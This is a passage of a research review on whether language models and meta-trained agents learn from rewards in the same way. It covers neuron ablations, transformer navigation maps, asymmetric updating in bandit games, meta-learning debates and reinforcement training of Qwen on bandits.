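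Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report neurons that predict whether a model will solve a problem, and others that track TD errors, defined here as changes in the model's chance of success from one paragraph of reasoning to the next. In a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, they set to zero the 1% of neurons in a layer that best predicted success, one layer at a time. Accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers, compared with 74.6% when they chose the neurons at random. Zeroing the best predictors barely affected factual recall in one layer of the model.

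The difference is striking, but Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Some of the chosen neurons may have very large activations, and disturbing those could ruin a long chain of reasoning regardless of what the neurons represent. In one layer, removing neurons picked by a general measure of importance also lowered performance by 27 percentage points. Neither study tested whether the model learns from wins and losses in a game.

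### A small transformer that builds a map

*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) studies a three-layer transformer that learns to navigate in context. Like Lee and colleagues, Fang and Rajan trained their model to predict the best action rather than to maximise reward. In each task, the transformer receives a record of mostly random exploration, then a location, and must output the best move from there.

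One set of tasks used a five-by-five grid with a reward in an unknown location. A list of ten random numbers identified each location, and the lists were new in every environment, so the transformer could not recognise a location from training. The other set used tree-shaped mazes. The test maze had 127 locations, and the possible moves were to stay, go back towards the root, or take either branch.

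In the grid, the transformer performed almost optimally once the record included one reward. Two Q-learning programs trained on the same record did clearly worse, as expected, since they started with no knowledge of grids. The transformer also found shortcuts in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves, even when the record contained only a roundabout route. In the tree maze, its advantage over Q-learning was clearest from places that appeared in the record only after the last reward. Q-learning passes value back only along moves in the record, but the transformer seems to have learned that moves can be reversed.

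To see how it did this, Fang and Rajan projected its activations for each location onto two dimensions. The points showed no order after one step of exploration but roughly formed the grid after 250, even when the record contained no reward. The same location had similar activations in different environments, even though the numbers describing it were different. In tree mazes, the activations reflected the main branches more than exact positions.

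The researchers then looked for signs of standard algorithms. A linear probe could decode the value of each grid location, but it worked better when they defined value by straight-line distance to the reward than by the available moves, so it was probably decoding position on the map. In tree mazes, the probe could decode value only within two or three steps of the reward. The transformer also didn't seem to plan a route when choosing, because it still chose correctly when they blocked its attention to places between the start and the reward.

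For the grid, Fang and Rajan propose that the transformer

1. joins neighbouring moves from the record into a map;
2. works out the angle from the current location to the reward;
3. picks the move closest to that angle.

If the agent is at (1, 1) and the reward is at (4, 3), the angle from the agent to the reward is about 34° above horizontal, so the agent should move right. Probes could read both position and angle by the second layer. Blocking attention to records near the start or the reward hurt performance when done in that layer, but not in the other two. A more direct test would be to change the angle inside the network to 90° and check whether the agent moves up.

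The tree maze needs a different method. The best move is back towards the root everywhere except at six places on the path from the root to the reward. The transformer appears to mark records that lie on this path before it is given its starting location. It then checks the records of its current location. If one is marked, it takes the move that record indicates. Otherwise, it goes back towards the root. When the researchers let the last layer attend only to records of the current location, the transformer's choices were unaffected. When they also excluded records on the path, its choices got worse.

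Fang and Rajan conclude that neither method fits the standard types of reinforcement learning. This is convincing for the grid, but the tree method is closer to familiar algorithms. Marking a path outwards from a reward resembles the way TD learning passes value backwards, with a yes-or-no label in place of a number. A planner could also mark the path in advance. The experiments are evidence against planning at the moment of choice, which Wang and colleagues' 2016 agent seemed to do, judging by its behaviour.

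### Do the two systems compute in the same way?

It is not yet known whether the internal computations match. Llama has features that resemble the temporal-difference (TD) errors in Q-learning, while the small transformer navigates without a useful estimate of value in most of its maze. But the studies differ in their tasks, training and what the researchers looked for. Demircan and colleagues did not test for an angle to the goal, and Fang and Rajan looked for values rather than TD errors.

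Applying the small transformer's tests to Llama could lead to a different conclusion. In an open grid with a fixed goal, the value of a location depends only on its distance from the goal, so a feature in Llama that tracked distance would also correlate with the Q-values. Comparing the feature with Q-values learned from random rewards would not show whether it tracked only distance, because those Q-values do not follow distance. Llama's prompt also gave the coordinates of every location, which made building a map less necessary.

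The choice of layer also affects the comparison. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examined small transformers trained on sequences with a hidden state. The last layer's activations matched the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian, but the activations just after attention had a clearly different structure. Attention combined contributions from past tokens, giving less weight to more distant ones, much as the second learner at the start of this section does with rewards. A researcher who compared the activations just after attention in one network with the last layer of another might wrongly conclude that the networks work differently. Training matters too. Kuo and colleagues found that agents trained only for reward could play almost optimally without learning compact beliefs.

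Proofs show that attention can run TD learning, and *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) extends them to methods that also improve the choice of actions. These proofs do not settle what a language model or a reward-trained agent actually computes. No published study seems to have examined both on the same task with the same method. Mikulik and colleagues' simulation test might be adapted for this, with lesions to check that the matching states affect choices in both systems.

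Such a study could also test whether asymmetric updating is real. Demircan and colleagues used a Q-learning model with one learning rate for all errors, so their results don't settle this. Researchers would need to find a feature that represents the value of each machine, then compare how a win and a loss change it when both produce prediction errors of the same size at the same point in a game. If the learner updates asymmetrically, the value should change more after the win. If the learner is only reluctant to switch, the value should change by the same amount after both, even if the next choice stays the same.

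## Deciding what an idealised agent shows about a language model

Researchers can draw some conclusions about a language model from a trained agent even without comparing their internal computations. The similar asymmetry that Schubert and colleagues found in both might support any of four claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Training across many tasks can produce asymmetric updating | A trained agent that updates asymmetrically, by a measure that finds no asymmetry in a Bayesian player |
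| Asymmetric updating is optimal for a stated set of tasks | A computed optimum, or a proof that no symmetric learner earns as much |
| A language model updates asymmetrically for the same reason as the agent | A change in the supposed cause that affects both systems in the same way |
| The agent and the language model use the same mechanism | Matching internal parts, and matching effects when researchers alter them |

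Evidence for one of these claims may have little bearing on the others. For instance, two learners could share a mechanism that is far from optimal.

### What the agents show on their own

A single agent is enough to show that training across tasks can produce a behaviour. Schubert and colleagues' agents had never seen human writing or choices, so they cannot have learned the pattern by imitating people. Claude's similar pattern therefore need not come from human text either. But the fits assumed constant learning rates, so they show only that training can produce choices that look asymmetric.

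The claim of optimality is harder to defend, because no prior justifies unequal learning rates for machines with fixed payout probabilities, like those the agents trained on. A prior can justify them for machines whose payout probabilities change. Suppose a machine pays nothing until it starts, then pays 1 on every pull, and has a 10% chance of starting before each pull while idle. Until the first win, the estimate for the next pull is 0.1. A loss leaves the estimate at 0.1, a learning rate of 0, and a win raises it to 1, a learning rate of 1.

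Now suppose a machine pays 1 on every pull until it breaks for good, with a 10% chance of breaking before each pull. A win leaves the estimate of the next payout at 0.9 and a loss lowers it to 0, so the ideal player learns only from losses. Whether it is rational to learn more from wins, more from losses, or equally from both depends on the tasks.

### Can training explain a learner?

Psychologists have long explained human behaviour through rational analysis, in which they state a goal and an environment, derive the best behaviour, and compare it with what people do. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-learned models of cognition*, propose replacing the derivation with a meta-trained network. Training needs only sample tasks, so the method works even when nobody can write down the prior or carry out the Bayesian calculation. They present the network as a tool for finding good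 behaviour and make no claim about how people came to learn as they do. They also accept that training may not find the optimum, and that in complex settings nobody can check whether it has.

In one of the 22 commentaries published with the article, Margherita Calderan and Antonino Visalli object that the choice of training tasks, optimiser and starting weights is an assumption, like a prior, and needs as much justification. Binz and colleagues reply that researchers can collect sample tasks, for example by asking people to produce them. This is a reasonable answer for studies of people but helps less with language models, because it is unclear which passages in a sample of web pages would count as practice for a slot machine game.

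In *Probabilistic Programming versus Meta-Learning as Models of Cognition*, Ong, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) favour models whose assumptions researchers write out as a program. They think it is a strength that researchers have to state the inference problem, because doing so can tell them about the mind under study. Binz and colleagues answer that researchers can also state a task distribution and then train a model on samples from it. Schubert and colleagues did this by drawing payout probabilities from a uniform distribution, so their agents' assumptions are clear, but it is still unknown whether the language model shares them.

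Erin Grant's objection in *The meta-learning toolkit needs stronger constraints* (2024) applies most directly here. Grant argues that meta-learned models are so flexible that a match with behaviour is hard to interpret, and wants them constrained by other kinds of evidence, such as neural recordings. For a language model, the equivalent would be experiments on its activations.

In another commentary, Kate Nussenbaum and Catherine Hartley propose varying an agent's training tasks and its capacity separately to study why children learn differently from adults. The same approach could help explain the asymmetry. If the asymmetry shrinks as the network grows, limited capacity is a likely cause. If it changes mainly with the training tasks, it is more likely to be an adaptation to them.

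In their reply to the commentaries, Binz and colleagues describe language models as a special case of meta-learned models, trained on the same objective with the whole internet as data. This is right about prediction, since log loss favours the posterior predictive. But Schubert and colleagues trained their agents for reward, a different objective. Binz and colleagues also cite the agents' asymmetry as a sign that some emotion-like processes emerge from meta-learning, which is premature while the asymmetry might be an artefact of the fit.

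### Predicting text and earning reward

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and others also explain language models by their training, but they emphasise that the models are trained to predict text. They reason that a text predictor should do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is probable text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

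This could happen, for example, if the model's imperfect decoding favours the right word over another by 9 to 1, but the other word is 20 times as common in text. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 20 to 9 for the wrong word. Relying on what is common, which is sensible for predicting uncertain text, is therefore harmful for decoding a cipher. McCoy's group later found that OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, did much better on rare tasks but was still sensitive to probability.

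The same tendency could affect a bandit game. For example, Claude's choices depended partly on the machines' letters, which could not happen with the agents. The agents also had to earn reward, while a text predictor may reproduce what players in its training text tend to do. If people in such texts stay with a machine after a loss 60% of the time, an ideal predictor would give "stay" a probability of 60%. Claude 1.2 always gave its most probable answer, so it would stay every time, and a learning model fitted to its choices would have a much lower learning rate for losses than one fitted to people's.

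This could explain why Claude's asymmetry was much stronger than people's, though nobody has shown that it does. Researchers could check with an open model by recording the probabilities it gives to both machines instead of only its top answer. If the model is imitating people, those probabilities should be closer than its top answers to the proportions in which people choose each machine.

### Playing well or copying people

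A model that plays well and a model that copies people will make the same choices in any game that people play well. The casino games are poorly suited to distinguishing them, because people, Claude and the agents all improved there and all gave similar fits. Researchers need a game in which insensitivity to losses makes a player do worse.

The breaking machine could provide one if the player were allowed to leave it at any time for a sure payment of 0.5 per pull. The best strategy is to stay while the machine pays and leave after the first loss. A player with Claude's fitted learning rate of 0.08 for losses and a starting estimate of 0.9 would still have an estimate of 0.502 after seven losses, so it would leave only after the eighth. The seven extra pulls would cost it 3.5 in sure payments. With a starting machine and a long game, the same slow response to losses would be an advantage.

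To find out what a language model does, researchers could let it play a series of machines of one kind, then a series of the other kind, without stating the rule. People and newly trained agents would play the same games. The possible results would mean different things:

- The model learns to leave breaking machines quickly and to wait for starting ones. Its response to losses then adapts to the task, as that of a good player should.
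- The model waits too long at breaking machines, and so do people. This would make copying more plausible.
- The model waits too long but people do not. Imitating people's play in this game would then be a poor explanation, and a general habit of repeating choices would be a better one.

Even the second result would not prove copying. A model might have acquired a fixed habit because it worked well in most of its training, and the habit would persist in a game where it works badly. Researchers could test the effect of text directly by training copies of one small language model on different game records, some from players who update symmetrically and others from players who do not. If each copy later plays like the players in its records, training on text can produce the asymmetry, though this would not show that it did so in Claude.

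Testing whether the agents and the language model stay with a machine for the same reason also requires a test on the agents. If heavy discounting made them settle for the first machine that paid, agents trained without it should switch more readily when many pulls remain. If the language model stays for the same reason, it should also switch more readily when the prompt specifies a hundred more visits than when it specifies two. If only the agents switched more readily, the explanation would not apply to the language model.

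Even if an idealised agent and a language model behaved alike for the same reason, that would not show that they use the same mechanism. In their commentary, McCoy and Tom Griffiths describe using meta-learning to give a neural network the learning preferences of a Bayesian model built on symbolic rules. The network could then learn formal language patterns from a few examples, but it represented them as vectors. Results from small networks have also transferred poorly to larger language models, as the disputes over gradient descent and induction heads show.

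### Human ratings and scale

Unlike the small agents, most language models that people use were trained further using human ratings of their answers. Results from Llama 2 suggest that this training may strengthen the asymmetry.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, separate human-like answers from rational ones by asking questions on which the two differ. They gave 16 questions from psychology experiments to 12 language models, 100 times each. In one of the six questions about preferences, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between another $500 for certain and a coin flip for $1,000 or nothing. A person who has just received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for certain and a coin flip to lose $1,000 or nothing. The final amounts are the same, but most people take the certain option in the first case and gamble in the second.

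The other ten questions concern beliefs, such as how to combine new evidence with a known base rate. These are the results for the largest model from each company, counting a question if most of the model's answers were of the type shown:

| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
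| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Larger and newer models tended to be more rational about beliefs but more human-like in their preferences. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, answered five of the belief questions correctly, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. Bini and colleagues conjecture that human ratings explain part of the change in preferences, and that more data and computing power explain part of the change in beliefs. Testing the effect of ratings would require comparing the same model before and after training on them.

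Many of these questions are famous, and the correct answers were probably in the models' training data. A forecasting task gives somewhat better evidence. The models had to predict the next value in a series where each value partly carried over to the next. Small models overestimated how much carried over, as people do, while larger ones came close to the true amount. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

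These results are evidence against treating a language model as simply human-like or rational. A choice in a bandit task depends on both beliefs and preferences. A model could estimate a machine's payout correctly and still keep choosing it because of a human-like attitude to risk. If researchers fit the model's choices without accounting for such attitudes, they might mistake this for biased learning. They should therefore also ask the model to estimate each payout, although its stated estimate may not be the one that determines its choice.

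It is also hard to extrapolate from small agents to language models, because a larger network may both learn more accurately from evidence and reproduce human preferences more faithfully. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a language model uses the same strategy as a small agent, only without the errors.

### Written reasoning

Neither Schubert and colleagues' agents nor Claude 1.2 wrote out any reasoning before choosing a machine, but many models in 2026 do. A model that counts wins and losses in writing can follow a procedure that its network could not carry out in a single pass.

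*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) offers some evidence on what this changes in a logic task. It generates conversations in which general rules have exceptions, using made-up words so that a model cannot rely on memorised facts. In a simplified example, zents normally hum and Pell is a zent, so the answer to "Does Pell hum?" is yes. If the next message says that Pell is an exception, the answer becomes no.

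The researchers tested nine models in 900 conversations with 18,390 questions. They looked at cases where a model had just answered yes, and measured

bias gap = accuracy after supporting evidence − accuracy after contrary evidence.

Most models had a clear gap on general rules with exceptions. GPT-5.1 had a gap of 0.94 and answered correctly after only 3.5% of the contrary messages. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 0.67 when it answered directly and 0.01 when it reasoned at length. The weights were the same in both cases, so the written reasoning must have caused the difference. Reasoning also reduced the gap from 0.30 to 0.07 on problems in which categories inherit properties from broader categories.

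But reasoning does not reliably remove the gap. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, and had a gap of 0.67 on general rules, though none on inherited properties. Two Gemma models had gaps below 0.1 without extended reasoning. A third Gemma model had no gap at first, but had a gap of 0.26 after the researchers changed the order of the questions.

Model size also did not reliably predict the gap. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a larger gap than the 8-billion version on general rules (0.55 against 0.22) but a smaller one on inherited properties (0.36 against 0.48).

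The gap is ambiguous in the same way as a fitted asymmetry. A model that always repeated "yes" would have the largest possible gap, 1, without weighing any evidence, because it would be right after all supporting evidence and wrong after all contrary evidence. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also asked whether each message strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of the contrary messages as weakening it, but gave the right new answer after only 20.3% of them. This looks more like reluctance to change an answer than failure to understand the contrary evidence.

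However, recognition may depend on how the researchers ask. When they asked about the message first, Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning recognised 41% of contrary messages, down from 80%. The task also involves no rewards, and evidence does not accumulate gradually, so the results cannot establish how a model learns from slot machines. But they show that a comparison with an agent should test the same model both with and without written reasoning.

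### Training a language model on bandits

A more direct way to narrow the gap between the two systems is to give a language model the agent's training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Greedy Wins* with Qwen 2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion weights. The training games had five machines and lasted 50 pulls. Some models trained on machines where each pull won or lost, and others on machines whose payouts followed bell curves. Before each choice, the model received each machine's play count and average payout so far, then wrote out its reasoning.

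The researchers compared several kinds of training. One rewarded the model with the payouts themselves. Another gave it a reward of 1 whenever it chose the same machine as UCB, with its bonus for rarely tried machines. A third trained the model to reproduce written UCB calculations. They then tested the models on 64 new games of 300 pulls. These are the results for the larger model on bell-curve payouts, with three simpler players for comparison:

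| Player | Average reward | Best machine chosen | Games in which it never chose the best machine after about pull 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0 |
| Trained on payouts | 1.01 | 79.8% | 1 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 5 |
| Trained on UCB calculations | 1.05 | 81.3% | 4 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 2 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5% | 0 |
| Always the highest average so far | 1.01 | 71.7% | 16 |

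Training clearly helped, and the improvement carried over to games six times as long as the training games. The 3-billion-weight model was harder to train. It learned from UCB's choices or calculations but did not improve when its reward depended only on how good the chosen machine was.

Chen and colleagues warn that the trained models also give up on the best machine too early more often than the untrained model does. But the counts are small, with a difference of at most five games to none, and the model trained on payouts did no worse than UCB. The change in overall behaviour is clearer, since untrained Qwen chose the machine with the highest average so far in 65% of pulls and the trained models did so in 92–97%.

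The model rewarded for matching UCB usually wrote down a slightly different formula. UCB's bonus for a machine pulled n times out of t total pulls is C√(ln t / n), where C sets the strength of exploration. The model replaced ln t with ln(n + 1). For a machine pulled four times, with C = 0.5, the correct bonus rises from 0.54 at pull 100 to 0.60 at pull 300, so UCB eventually tries a neglected machine again. The model's bonus stays at 0.32, so it can permanently abandon a good machine after a few unlucky pulls. It still earned slightly more than UCB on average.

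This is good evidence that training across bandit games can make a language model commit early, as it can a small agent. It is weaker evidence about models without such training, since untrained Qwen explored more. It also cannot show whether a model updates differently after wins and losses, because the prompt supplied each machine's average, which already weights them properly.

A small change to the experiment would test that. Before and after training the model for reward, the researchers could give it pairs of histories that differ in only one win or loss, with every outcome listed in order in the prompt. If training made the model respond more equally to wins and losses, its original asymmetry was probably not a good adaptation to these games. If training increased the asymmetry, there would be a much stronger case that it helps this kind of network, even though an ideal Bayesian player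 would not need it.
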